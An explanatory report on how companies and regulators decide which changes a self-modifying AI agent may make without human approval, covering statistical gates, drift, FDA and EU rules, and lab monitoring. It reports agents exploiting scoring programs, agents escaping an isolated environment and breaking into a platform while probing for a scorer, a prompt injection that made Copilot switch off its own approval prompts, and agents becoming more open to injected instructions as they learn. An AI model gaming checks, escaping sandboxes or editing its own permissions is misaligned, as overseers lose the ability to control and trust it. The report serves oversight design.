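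The assumption can fail without any hostile intent. Agents exploited scoring programs in both the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Infinity Machine* because higher scores counted as success. A much larger incident in 2026 involved around 1,200 OpenAI agents and a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* explains that the agents were trying to find out how a supposed scorer would judge their work, but no such scorer existed. A system selected for passing a check has a similar reason to study how that check works.

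A protected core still helps in this situation, because the system lacks write access to it regardless of its goals. But that protection depends on the isolation around the core. Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* describes a separate incident in September, in which an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. If a company has evidence that its agent is working around restrictions, it should suspend automatic approval for every lever, including the narrow ones, until people have found out how the agent is doing it. The checker's error rate was measured on an agent that wasn't doing this, so it no longer predicts how many bad changes will pass.

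## What happens when many approved changes add up?

Even an agent that hides nothing can get worse through changes that each passed the gate. *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model repeatedly edits another agent's harness. In one run, the agent handled customer service for a simulated telecom company. The system added a reminder rule in each of five consecutive rounds, and the gate admitted all five. The share of tasks that the agent solved within company policy rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. A sixth reminder lowered it to 80.7%.

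The gate's rule was that a change must not break any task the agent had already solved. But the agent had two attempts at each task, and one success was enough. If it succeeds with probability $p$ per attempt, the test counts the task as solved with probability $1-(1-p)^2$, which hides the early stages of a decline:

| Success per attempt | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
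| Counted as solved | 100% | 99% | 96% | 91% | 84% | 75% |

Suppose five edits each lower the success rate per attempt by ten percentage points. The first edit lowers the recorded score by one point, and the fifth lowers it by nine.

This explains a slow build-up, but probably not the whole case. A 14-point fall means the agent failed many tasks twice, and a full test of the sixth edit should have revealed that. The paper's text describes running each candidate before the gate decides, but its published algorithm shows runs only of the version already in use. The results showing the damage may therefore have reached the gate a round too late. Under the settings used, changes of up to 5% in the number of tasks solved per round also did not count, so a slide from 100% to 94.7% could pass in two steps.

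A reviewing model detected that the five earlier edits were all of one type but approved the sixth, because 41 of the 45 improvements predicted for the earlier edits had occurred and the records showed no regressions. The system later replaced the accumulated reminders, and the score recovered to 99.1% by round nine. Another run, on research questions, didn't recover. Its score fell from 73.8% in round four to 49.5% in round fifteen, far more than the 8.5-point margin of error for one round.

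### Small losses and rare mistakes

Suppose 50 edits to the support agent each lower its success rate by 0.2 points, taking it from 90% to 80%. Detecting one of these losses would take about 280,000 conversations per version, or nearly four years at 200 a day, whereas 155 per version are enough to detect the total drop. A gate can also allow small losses by design. The gate in *Infinity Machine* lets a score fall by up to 0.03 per change, so ten admitted changes could lower it by 0.30.

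The chance that at least one larger mistake gets through grows with the number of bad changes proposed. If a checker passes 1% of bad changes and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of 100 is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The chance is the same whether these are different proposals over several years or repeated attempts at a single change. To keep it below 5%, the checker could pass only about one bad change in 2,000. To show that its checker is that good, the company would need to test it on about 6,000 bad changes without a miss.

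### Spending a fixed error budget

An error budget limits the chance of a mistake over the whole series of changes. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical tests that share one budget, $\delta$. Each attempt to admit a change works as follows:

1. The system proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
2. It picks one and freezes it, along with the current version and the scoring rule.
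3. It reserves part of the budget, $\alpha_k$ for the $k$th test, before it sees any results.
4. It compares the two versions on newly drawn cases and admits the change only if the evidence is strong enough for $\alpha_k$.
5. It records the spending, even if the test failed or stopped halfway.

One possible schedule is $\alpha_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$. These amounts never add up to more than $\delta$, however many tests there are, so

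$$P(\text{at least one admitted change is not an improvement}) \leq \sum_k \alpha_k \leq \delta$$

The tests can depend on each other, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it. The program that tracks the budget must also be in the protected core, because an agent that could reset the count could use the budget twice.

The system can measure the evidence for a change by betting on it. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and, in each comparison, stakes a fifth of what it has on the new version. A win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. The gate admits the change when the money reaches $1/\alpha_k$. If the change is no improvement, the money isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches that level is at most $\alpha_k$.

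The table shows what this requires with a total budget of 5%. The last column comes from Wu and colleagues' calculation for a change that wins 55% of comparisons and loses the rest, with at most 512 comparisons.

| Test | Error allowed, $\alpha_k$ | Wins in a row that would be enough | Chance of admitting the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 21 | 23.6% |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 27 | 15.1% |
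| 10th | 0.045% | 43 | 4.6% |
| 40th | 0.003% | 58 | 1.0% |

So the budget makes the gate stricter over time, and the agent has more and more good changes rejected. A better test would help a little, but Wu and colleagues calculate that no test with the same limits could admit this improvement more than 14.6% of the time at the tenth attempt. They also prove that if the evidence in any one test can favour a change only up to a fixed strength, the system will eventually stop admitting changes. The company could start a new 5% budget every year, but over ten years the guarantee would then allow a 50% chance of a mistake.

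In simulations with small improvements, the shared budget let through about 0.32 good changes per run of 40 rounds, compared with 1.30 for a gate that allowed a 5% error on every test. The budget also let through a change that wasn't an improvement in fewer runs (0.15%, compared with 3.9%), but almost all of the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect. On a set of numerical problems, neither gate made any mistakes. A gate that relied on eight comparisons admitted a harmful change in 76.5% of runs. These experiments support careful testing but provide little evidence that a shared budget is worth the good changes it blocks.

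The evidence from real training is more limited. The paper's revised version treats its earlier training results as exploratory, because the published bounds don't support some of the reported acceptances. It adds one short run with an image classifier, in which the gate accepted a change that gained 11.9 points and then rejected one with no measurable gain.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested two versions of this budget on agents that edit their own harnesses, with 200 validation examples per benchmark. One version never admitted a change, and the other admitted three across all its runs. The paper's alternative, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad changes among those admitted, rather than the chance of admitting any bad change. Each admission raises the error rate the gate may allow on later tests, so the gate doesn't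 have to keep getting stricter.

One experiment compared TRUST with a simple gate that admits any change with a higher validation score, using two models, three benchmarks and 30 rounds per run. Under the simple gate, 45.6% of admitted changes were not improvements on separate test questions, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. Yet the agents' final gains averaged 23.6 points under the simple gate and 24.8 under TRUST, and the simple gate did better in two of the six model-benchmark combinations. Most of its mistakes must therefore have been small compared with its successes. However, the worst fall during a run averaged 5.0 points under the simple gate and 0.05 under TRUST.

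TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. In the experiments, a change counted as bad only if it lost at least ten points. Five admitted changes that each lost nine points would together lose 45 points without breaking the guarantee. Wu and colleagues report that Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem in medical prediction software in 2021 and called it bio-creep. Each new version may be slightly worse than the last, and the tolerated losses accumulate.

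### When the score rises and security falls

Requiring a real improvement each time prevents bio-creep, but only in the score that the gate measures. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, examined what else changes as an agent improves. They let agents in a simulated online bank learn from harmless tasks, using three methods that store experience as skills, workflows or memories. They then tested the agents on separate tasks, some of which contained injected content, meaning instructions that an attacker had hidden in text the agent might read. With a method called SkillOpt and the model Qwen 3.7 Flash, the results were:

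| Measure | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed correctly | 74.1% | 83.7% |
| Attacks in which the agent encountered the injected content | 82.0% | 94.3% |
| Success of the attacks it encountered | 60.5% | 56.2% |
| Success of all attacks | 49.6% | 53.0% |

The agent resisted a slightly larger share of the attacks it encountered, but it encountered more of them. The overall rate, which is the product of the two rows above it, rose from $0.820 \times 0.605$ to $0.943 \times 0.562$. A test that gave the agent the injected text directly would have shown an improvement in security.

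The higher score on ordinary tasks also hides some losses. The agent newly completed 23 tasks but failed 10 that it had completed before. This implies about 135 tasks, 100 of which it had originally completed, so it lost a tenth of what it could do before. The rise in successful attacks is only 3.4 points and comes from one model in a simulation, which makes it a weak basis for estimating the risk in a real bank, but it occurred without any malicious training data.

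*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports similar problems in other self-evolving agents, including some built on Gemini-2.5-Pro. Agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and they introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools. To catch such drift, a company has to test security separately, in conditions where the agent can choose what to read.

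### Comparing with a version that stays fixed

Li and Zhu measured the total effect by comparing the agent before and after learning. A company can do the same by keeping a frozen baseline, a version that a person has reviewed and that doesn't change when the agent does. If each of $K$ changes may lose up to $m$ points against the previous version, the total loss can reach $Km$. Requiring every version to stay within $m$ points of the baseline limits the total loss to $m$, apart from errors in the test. In the example with 50 small losses, the gate would compare 80% with 90% instead of 80% with 80.2%.

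A company should compare new versions of an agent with the best version so far as well as with the original. In the telecom run, the agent started at 89.5%, so a comparison with the original alone would not have revealed the later drop from 100% to 94.7%. The company also has to test the best version again on new cases, because the highest score in a long series is often partly luck.

The company should run the baseline and the current version on the same recent conversations, because comparing this month's score with last year's would mix changes in the agent with changes in what customers ask. The company should also count the tasks whose outcomes differ, as in the measure of blast radius, because gains and losses can cancel out in the score. In the bank simulation, 33 of about 135 outcomes changed while the score rose by less than ten points.

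Some of these cases have to stay out of the process that selects changes, or the agent can gradually adapt to the test. Gao and colleagues correct for reused validation cases. On one benchmark, 23.3% of admitted changes weren't improvements without the correction, compared with 10% at the correction's default setting and none at a stricter one.

### Limiting changes between reviews

Comparing the agent with a frozen baseline reveals a loss only after enough conversations, and the agent may keep changing in the meantime. At five conversations a day, detecting a ten-point fall takes about a month. An agent that makes 200 changes a year would add about 17 more by then, and any of them could be responsible. Limiting the rate of change leaves fewer possible causes to check and gives the test time to detect a loss.

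The limit should count changes made with the same lever, since these are especially likely to interact. Chen and colleagues' reviewing model had a similar rule, which was supposed to block a lever if the system had used it in at least two of the last three rounds and fewer than 40% of the predicted improvements had come true. For the reminders, 91% had come true, so the rule didn't apply. A limit of three changes per lever, regardless of success rate, would have stopped the reminders around the time the score peaked.

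Another way to limit interactions is to keep separate versions of the agent for different kinds of tasks. When Chen and colleagues did this for the research questions, the final score was 87.4% instead of 49.5%. They measured both scores on the tasks they had used to develop the changes, so the advantage may be smaller on new ones.

When the agent reaches its limit, a person should compare the current version with the baseline. Suppose the support agent has added five instructions over several months: ask why the customer is leaving, mention that they can pause the subscription, check for unpaid bills, ask for the account name, and confirm before any cancellation. Each seems reasonable and might pass a test that measures how many requests are resolved. Someone who reads all five together can see that the agent now puts customers through a long series of questions and checks before letting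 them cancel.

The reviewer needs the differences in text, the tasks whose outcomes changed, and the results of the security tests. For memory and weights, the behavioural results matter most, because the changes may be too long to read or not readable at all. The reviewer can then make the current version the new baseline or go back to the old baseline. The agent should never change the baseline on its own, because the comparison would no longer show all the accumulated change.

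With a review after every 20 changes, an agent that makes 200 changes a year needs ten reviews a year. No experiment described here tests whether 20 is the right number. Reviewing every 20 changes also doesn't guarantee that the damage stays small, since 20 changes that each lose two points would add up to a loss of 40. The company therefore needs to compare the agent with the baseline between reviews, and should hold the next review early if the difference grows quickly.

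### What a removed change leaves behind

Removing a bad change may not remove what the agent has built on it. In Tallam's small experiment, 68% of a shift in style remained after the old character file was restored, though the cause is uncertain. The saved workarounds that Gong and colleagues warn about can also persist after the original memory is deleted. Once an agent has turned a workaround into a general skill, perhaps without the conditions that made it safe, later tasks use the skill without retrieving that memory.

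The effects of a change are harder to remove from a successor model. In one experiment with HarnessX, Chen and colleagues used the same records to edit the harness and to train the model inside it, so that the model would learn strategies from successive harnesses. The training data covered the last four rounds. If the team had removed a harness edit, records produced with that edit could have stayed in the training data for several more rounds, and the weights would have kept what the model had already learned from them.

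This could matter even when a team finds the fault quickly. In a separate run without model training, a new tool raised the score from 74.8% to 79.6%, but the agent passed some of the newly solved tasks by exploiting the format the scoring program expected. Adding a restriction took two rounds. If the model had also been training, it could have learned this exploit during those rounds and kept using it after the restriction was added.

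Reading the training data may not reveal the problem. Gong and colleagues cite research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the trait isn't visible in it. They also warn that finding the same fault in several successors doesn't prove they inherited it, because the fault may have another shared cause. To distinguish the two, a company needs records of what each successor was built from and has to test each one separately.

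With those records, the company can trace and repair whatever drew on a bad change, as in the method for faulty memories described earlier. To repair a model, it must return to the weights from before the change and retrain without the affected data. If the records are incomplete, it is safer to restore the whole baseline, including its memory and weights, and lose every change since the last review.

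## Which changes do regulators and developers already allow without fresh approval?

A company that reviews its agent after every 20 changes lets the changes in between go live if they meet conditions it set beforehand. Makers of medical software in the United States already have a similar arrangement. Retraining a diagnostic program on new scans can improve it, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and applying every few months would be slow and expensive.

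### Approving a change before anyone makes it

The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new marketing application for each one, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. Congress wrote these plans into law at the end of 2022. The FDA published its final guidance for AI in December 2024, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from 18 August 2025, according to The National Law Review.

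A plan has three parts, which describe the modifications, set out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

One device with such a plan is Caption Guidance, a heart-ultrasound program that the FDA authorised in February 2020. It guides a nurse or doctor with little ultrasound training in moving the probe until the image is usable. The FDA's rules for this type of device require a protocol for future changes, which must state how large a change can be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The protocol must also set the metrics, pass marks and methods for testing smaller changes.

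Suppose the manufacturer wants to retrain the part of the program that judges image quality, using scans from newer machines. The plan might then contain entries like these, which are invented for illustration:

| Part of the plan | What it settles | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What may change | Retrain the image-quality model on scans from newer machines |
| Modification protocol | How to make and test the change | Keep 500 scans out of training, and release the new version only if it agrees with expert readers at least as often as the old one |
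| Impact assessment | What could go wrong, and what limits the harm | Accuracy could fall for patients with obesity, so test their scans separately |

The plan's description lists the changes the manufacturer may make, and its protocol sets out the conditions that prompt each one. If a retrained version scores below the pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

A plan can't change what the device is for, so the manufacturer would have to apply again if it wanted the program to diagnose heart failure. The FDA also recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify. "Improve the guidance over time" would be too vague, as would "be more helpful".

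The guidance covers both updates that software implements by itself and updates that involve a human step. The plan should state which kind each update is, and whether it goes to every copy of the device or only some. Local updates are harder to oversee because 20 hospitals could end up with 20 different versions, each needing its own test.

Even when the plan lets a manufacturer make a change without a new application to the regulator, a person usually still approves it. Mondaq notes that quality-system obligations continue to apply, and ISO 13485, the international standard behind the current US rules, requires manufacturers to review and approve design changes before implementing them. If the software installs updates by itself, the manufacturer would presumably have to approve the update procedure instead of each update.

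The 2022 law also guards against drift. Makers bring many new devices to the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, the new device must be compared with the version that the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. This prevents a series of small permitted changes from becoming the standard for the next product.

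### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. Before selling such a system, its provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), this is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Read literally, the definition gives four cases:

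| | Compliance and purpose unaffected | Compliance affected or purpose altered |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider planned the change** | No new assessment | No new assessment |
| **Provider did not plan it** | No new assessment | New assessment |

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. These planned changes still have to leave the system compliant, and Annex IV requires the description to include the technical measures that will ensure this.

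Suppose that each week a hiring agent adjusts the weight it gives to experience and qualifications, within ranges its provider has documented. These adjustments need no new assessment. If the agent then adds a criterion the provider has not planned for, such as a short commute, the change may well affect compliance, because the criterion could disadvantage some groups of applicants.

Someone has to judge whether each unplanned change affects compliance. This is much harder than checking that a value falls within a permitted range, so a provider whose agent often changes itself has a strong reason to plan narrow changes in advance. The logs required by the Act help a little, because they can reveal situations likely to result in a substantial modification.

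For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A new assessment may therefore mean that the provider repeats its own checks, with no outside approval. The support agent wouldn't need an assessment at all, because closing subscriptions isn't on the high-risk list.

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So there is no experience with Article 43(4) to compare with the FDA's plans.

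The two schemes meet the conditions for automatic changes to different degrees.

| Condition | FDA change control plan | AI Act, Article 43(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit condition | Specific modifications with pass marks | A description of the changes, with no required pass mark for each one |
| Measured check | Tests with criteria fixed in advance | Measures to maintain compliance, with no required error rate for the checker |
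| Way back | A recommended mechanism to stop or reverse changes that miss their criteria | Not part of this article |

The recommendation about reversal comes from principles that the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2023. It covers the software, not the diagnoses that doctors made with a faulty version. The FDA's scheme is closer to a written trigger than the EU's is, but its tests can be no more accurate than the expert readings they use as a reference.

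### Do the laws on frontier AI require a person?

None of the main laws on the most capable AI models requires a person to approve a system's changes to itself. The Beijing red line against self-improvement without human approval remains a recommendation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to addressing self-modification. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how they decide whether a change to a model is large enough to require new disclosures, and how they manage risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. They could meet these requirements while regularly letting an agent rewrite its own prompt.

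New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, including incident reports within 72 hours, but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to assess risks such as loss of control. This may lead them to restrict self-modification, but the code does not require a person to approve each change.

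These laws also treat modification as something a company does to a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies the Californian and EU rules to OpenAI's models, covers models the company has deployed externally, and internal ones only in some cases, where a model might circumvent oversight. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The model that edited its own weights used a tiny fraction of that, about three hours per session. Yet edits of that kind wiped out a smaller model's accuracy, so compute is a poor guide to how much a direct edit can change a model.

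### What Anthropic and OpenAI describe

Without a legal duty to get approval, much depends on what developers choose to do, and most of the evidence about their choices comes from the developers themselves. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says public information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, a person gives a general instruction and oversees the work, and the AI does most of the task. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic reports no work at AL5, which would include deploying a solution without human involvement.

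But an AI system can be supervised without a person reading each action. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the flagged transcripts are one or two in every thousand. People therefore see roughly one in every one to two million transcripts through this route.

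This is escalation on a very large scale. The number of blocked actions doesn't measure how many harmful ones both systems missed. The figures also cover agents' actions in research and engineering generally, and lasting changes to the agents themselves are at most a part of those actions.

All of these numbers are self-reported. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR, an outside research nonprofit, studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic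 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also measured the speed of development rather than whether people approve changes. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed outside evaluators to verify its safety practices.

OpenAI's proposals concern an earlier step, the training that produces new weights. In September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its work on tasks, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They don't cover the use of the finished model. A training program changes the weights far too often for anyone to review each update, so OpenAI proposes controls on the process:

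- Agents and people check the training data.
- Developers track whether a model recognises that they are testing it, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- Transcripts go into storage that nobody can overwrite.
- A live monitor alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the run before it leads to harm.

The run can therefore stop without approval. But according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review before it advances from research to internal use, and again before outside release. The same asymmetry was risky for the support agent, which could tighten its own rules and leave customers unable to cancel. Pausing a training run mostly delays the developer, so an automatic stop makes more sense there.

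These accounts are also self-reported, and the September guidelines were partly aspirations. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", but by November it reported having introduced them.

People also remain involved because agents still fail at much of the work. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 35% of attempts to launch training runs. If the share of tasks that agents complete on their own keeps rising, people could drop out of the process without anyone deciding that their approval is unnecessary.

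OpenAI's position, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, is that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". The company also tracks self-improvement as a dangerous capability. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Both levels describe what a model can do, and a system well below them could still make a harmful change to its own prompt.

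### Settings that an agent can reach

Coding agents face a more immediate problem, because the files that hold their permissions are often in the same project as the code they edit. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this problem in GitHub Copilot, a coding agent in Microsoft's editor VS Code. Copilot needed approval to run commands but not to edit project files, including the one that held the editor's settings. An attacker could hide an instruction in text the agent would read, causing it to add a setting that turned off the approval prompts. The agent could then run any command. Microsoft fixed the flaw that month.

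Permission to edit files in the project had unintentionally let the agent change its own permissions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a safeguard against this. Its documentation from early 2026 describes a mode in which the agent can write to the project, but the folder with its own configuration stays read-only. The sandbox around the agent enforces this restriction, so it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The restriction no longer applies if the user starts the agent with full access to the computer.

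### LinkedIn's self-evolving support system

The clearest published case of automatic changes in a large product is a customer support agent. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, describe how LinkedIn's agent gets new prompts and retrieval settings, which control how it finds help articles. The cycle usually runs weekly, and newly published help content or a detected decline can also start it. For prompts, it works as follows:

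1. A model writes an initial set of prompts from the company's business rules.
2. The system runs each prompt on test cases and scores the results.
3. It keeps the best prompts, combines pairs of them and makes small changes to the combinations. It repeats this for several generations.
4. The winning prompt has to pass tests for regressions and then goes live in stages.
5. If the live system fails its safeguards, it returns to the previous version.

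Wang and colleagues don't describe any step where a person approves an individual prompt. People write the business rules, which the search can't change, and label some of the conversations used to calibrate the evaluators. The system either discards a prompt that violates a rule or gives it a score of zero. The underlying model stays fixed, and the agent keeps no memory of its own between sessions.

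LinkedIn's arrangement has a good fallback, which the team reports having used when the index of help content became polluted. Rebuilding the index would have taken hours. The system instead redirected questions to a pool of content known to be safe, which cut the recovery time to minutes.

The evidence for the checker is weaker. On 100 support chats, the automatic evaluation agreed with human labels 87% of the time (95% interval about 79% to 92%, if each chat counts once). That is respectable, since the human reviewers agreed with each other 92% of the time. But agreement can be high even for a judge that approves everything, and the paper gives no false-admit rate. It also doesn't explain how the filter recognises a prompt that breaks a business rule, or how often it misses one.

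The test of the prompt search was also small, with only 30 cases. Over two generations, the best prompt's accuracy at routing requests rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, or from 20 correct answers to 22. The search used these same cases to choose the best prompt, so some of the gain may be luck.

A live experiment produced much stronger results. LinkedIn randomly assigned users to the old agent, with its handwritten prompt, or to the self-evolving system.

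| Outcome | Old agent | Self-evolving system | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions resolved without a person | 33.7% | 42.7% | +9.0 points (8.4 to 9.6) |
| Cancellations completed without a person | 61.9% | 66.6% | +4.8 points (3.8 to 5.7) |
| Requests sent to the correct human team | 38.2% | 68.8% | +30.6 points (23.6 to 37.6) |

Customer satisfaction and escalations to staff did not get worse. The new system combined the evolved prompts with a better way of finding help articles, so the experiment doesn't show how much the automatic changes contributed. It also lasted only two weeks, enough for about two rounds of changes at one cycle a week, so it provides almost no evidence about drift. All the results come from LinkedIn's own team.

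### The same lever with and without a person

*AskALCF* (2026) describes another support system, an agent that helps people use high-performance computers. It takes the opposite approach and never changes automatically in response to records of its live work. A set of rules first assigns each failure to a cause, such as a missing document or a search that failed to find an existing one. Experts then review the diagnosis and propose limited changes to the rules, prompts or knowledge base, and the team tests each proposal against a fixed reference. Some repairs need a person anyway, because when no document contains the answer, someone who knows it has to write the missing page. LinkedIn's system has the same limitation.

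Customer-service agents can also get new weights this way. In *CARE* (2026), a retrained model replaces the current one only after a simulation test, an inspection of its test conversations and a comparison with the current model on live traffic. The system automatically compiles the simulation test from the company's written procedures and then freezes it, so every candidate is tested fairly on the same cases. However, an error in the procedures could end up in both the agent and its test.

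The table shows how the changes described above go live. Similarly, Uniphore's platform applies prompt changes automatically but requires a person to approve weight updates.

| Change | Does it need a person? | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications in an authorised FDA plan | No new application, but the manufacturer's own approval rules still apply | Law and guidance |
| LinkedIn: prompts and retrieval settings | Automatic after tests, with no individual approval described | Self-reported |
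| LinkedIn: business rules | The prompt search can't change them | Self-reported |
| AskALCF: prompts, rules and knowledge base | Experts review and propose each change | Self-reported |
| Codex: its own configuration folder | The agent can't write to it in the restricted mode | Vendor's documentation |
| OpenAI: pausing a training run | Automatic, with an alert to a person | Self-reported proposal |
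| OpenAI: moving a model to the next stage | A safety review is required | Self-reported |
| Anthropic: AI-led research and development | A human supervises, and no measured work is fully autonomous | Self-reported |

LinkedIn's system changes its prompts automatically, while AskALCF needs an expert to review each change. One likely reason is that LinkedIn has more traffic. An ordinary statistical test would need about 1,200 conversations per version to detect a five-point drop from 42.7% in the share of questions LinkedIn's agent resolves. LinkedIn would collect those in about nine hours at the volume of its live experiment. AskALCF supports a single computing centre and probably receives far fewer questions, so an expert who reads a proposed prompt may spot a problem weeks before a test could detect it.

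## How would the decision be made for one system, change by change?

Suppose an airline runs a support agent that answers questions, rebooks passengers and pays small refunds. The case is invented, as is every number without a named source. The agent handles 50 tasks an hour and resolves 90% of them. It has proposed eight kinds of change to itself: a higher retry limit, new wording for a rule in its prompt, a new skill, a memory entry, a higher refund limit, new adapter weights (a small set of extra weights attached to a fixed model), an edit to the test set, and a different logging level.

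For each lever, the airline asks seven questions in this order:

1. Is the lever in the protected core?
2. Does the airline keep the old version?
3. Do fixed limits bound what the agent can do to passengers and payments while the change is live?
4. Would anyone notice a fault within a stated time?
5. Has someone written down the trigger, or defined it with labelled cases?
6. Has someone measured the checker?
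7. Is there any error budget left?

If the lever is in the core, the agent is not allowed to use it. If the answer to any other question is "no", the change goes to a person. A lever that passes all seven questions is automatic, but if its checker is a model, a person also reviews the changes later because the model will pass some bad ones.

The core comes first because an agent that could write to the checker, the log or the saved versions could falsify every other answer. The old version and the limits on outside effects come next because a better checker can't replace either. Together with the time it takes to notice a fault, they determine how much damage a bad change does, and therefore how good the checker has to be. The trigger comes before the checker's measurement because nobody can count a checker's mistakes without knowing what it should have decided. The error budget comes last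 because it shrinks with each use. The airline can answer the other six questions once for each lever and keep those answers until something makes them out of date.

| Lever | What decides it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Retry limit | Passes every test, with a script as checker | Automatic |
| Wording of a prompt rule | Passes, but the checker is partly a model | Automatic with later review |
| Memory entry | Passes if it is a dated fact about one booking | Automatic with later review |
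| New skill | Nothing bounds its outside effects | Human approval |
| Adapter weights | Nobody has measured the checker | Human approval |
| Refund ceiling | In the core | Forbidden |
| Test set | In the core | Forbidden |
| Logging level | In the core | Forbidden |

### Why each lever gets its verdict

Even changes to the retry limit need tight restrictions, because a repeated refund call could pay the passenger twice. The system may therefore change the limit without review only for look-ups, such as searching for a flight, and must keep it between one and five.

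The agent may reword an existing prompt rule, such as "state the fee before asking the passenger to confirm", but it may not add one, which keeps the number of rules from growing. In one set of runs by Tayebati and colleagues, the agent went from a 1.7-point lead over an unmodified agent to a 1.6-point deficit as its active rules grew from 13 to 70, even though every rule had passed the gate. A second safeguard replayed saved cases under all the active rules together, but it checked for a large drop on a single case, and this loss was small and spread over many tasks. The decline appeared in one of five configurations with detailed records, so it shows a risk rather than a regular pattern.

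A memory entry might record that a passenger needs a wheelchair at the gate. A script can check that the entry belongs to an open booking, and a model can check that it states a fact rather than a disguised instruction, such as "passengers from this agency usually accept a voucher". Tallam argues that slow oversight is itself a risk in self-modifying agents, because a bad change keeps shaping the agent's memory. Each entry expires when the trip ends, which limits how far a bad one can spread before a person looks at it.

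A new skill can use permitted tools in ways nobody intended. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of a customer-service agent that writes itself a skill for sending bulk email. The guide suggests restricting new skills to tools the agent already has. That wouldn't be enough here, because the airline's agent is already allowed to email one passenger, and a skill could repeat that call for every passenger on every flight.

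The airline keeps its old adapter weights, so it can switch back in seconds, but it has no checker of known accuracy for new weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, says that training on past work favours the average case and may discard rare ways of recovering from errors. It concludes that any weight update invalidates earlier safety results, so the system needs new adversarial tests. It recommends trying a new behaviour in the prompt, memory or tools first, and training it into the weights only after it has proved stable. The airline could therefore delay most adapter updates until the same behaviour has worked as a prompt rule for some months.

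For the last three levers, "forbidden" means the agent has no write access, though it can still ask a person to make the change. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for companies that run many agents, likewise keeps refunds above a threshold under human control no matter how much autonomy the agent has earned elsewhere.

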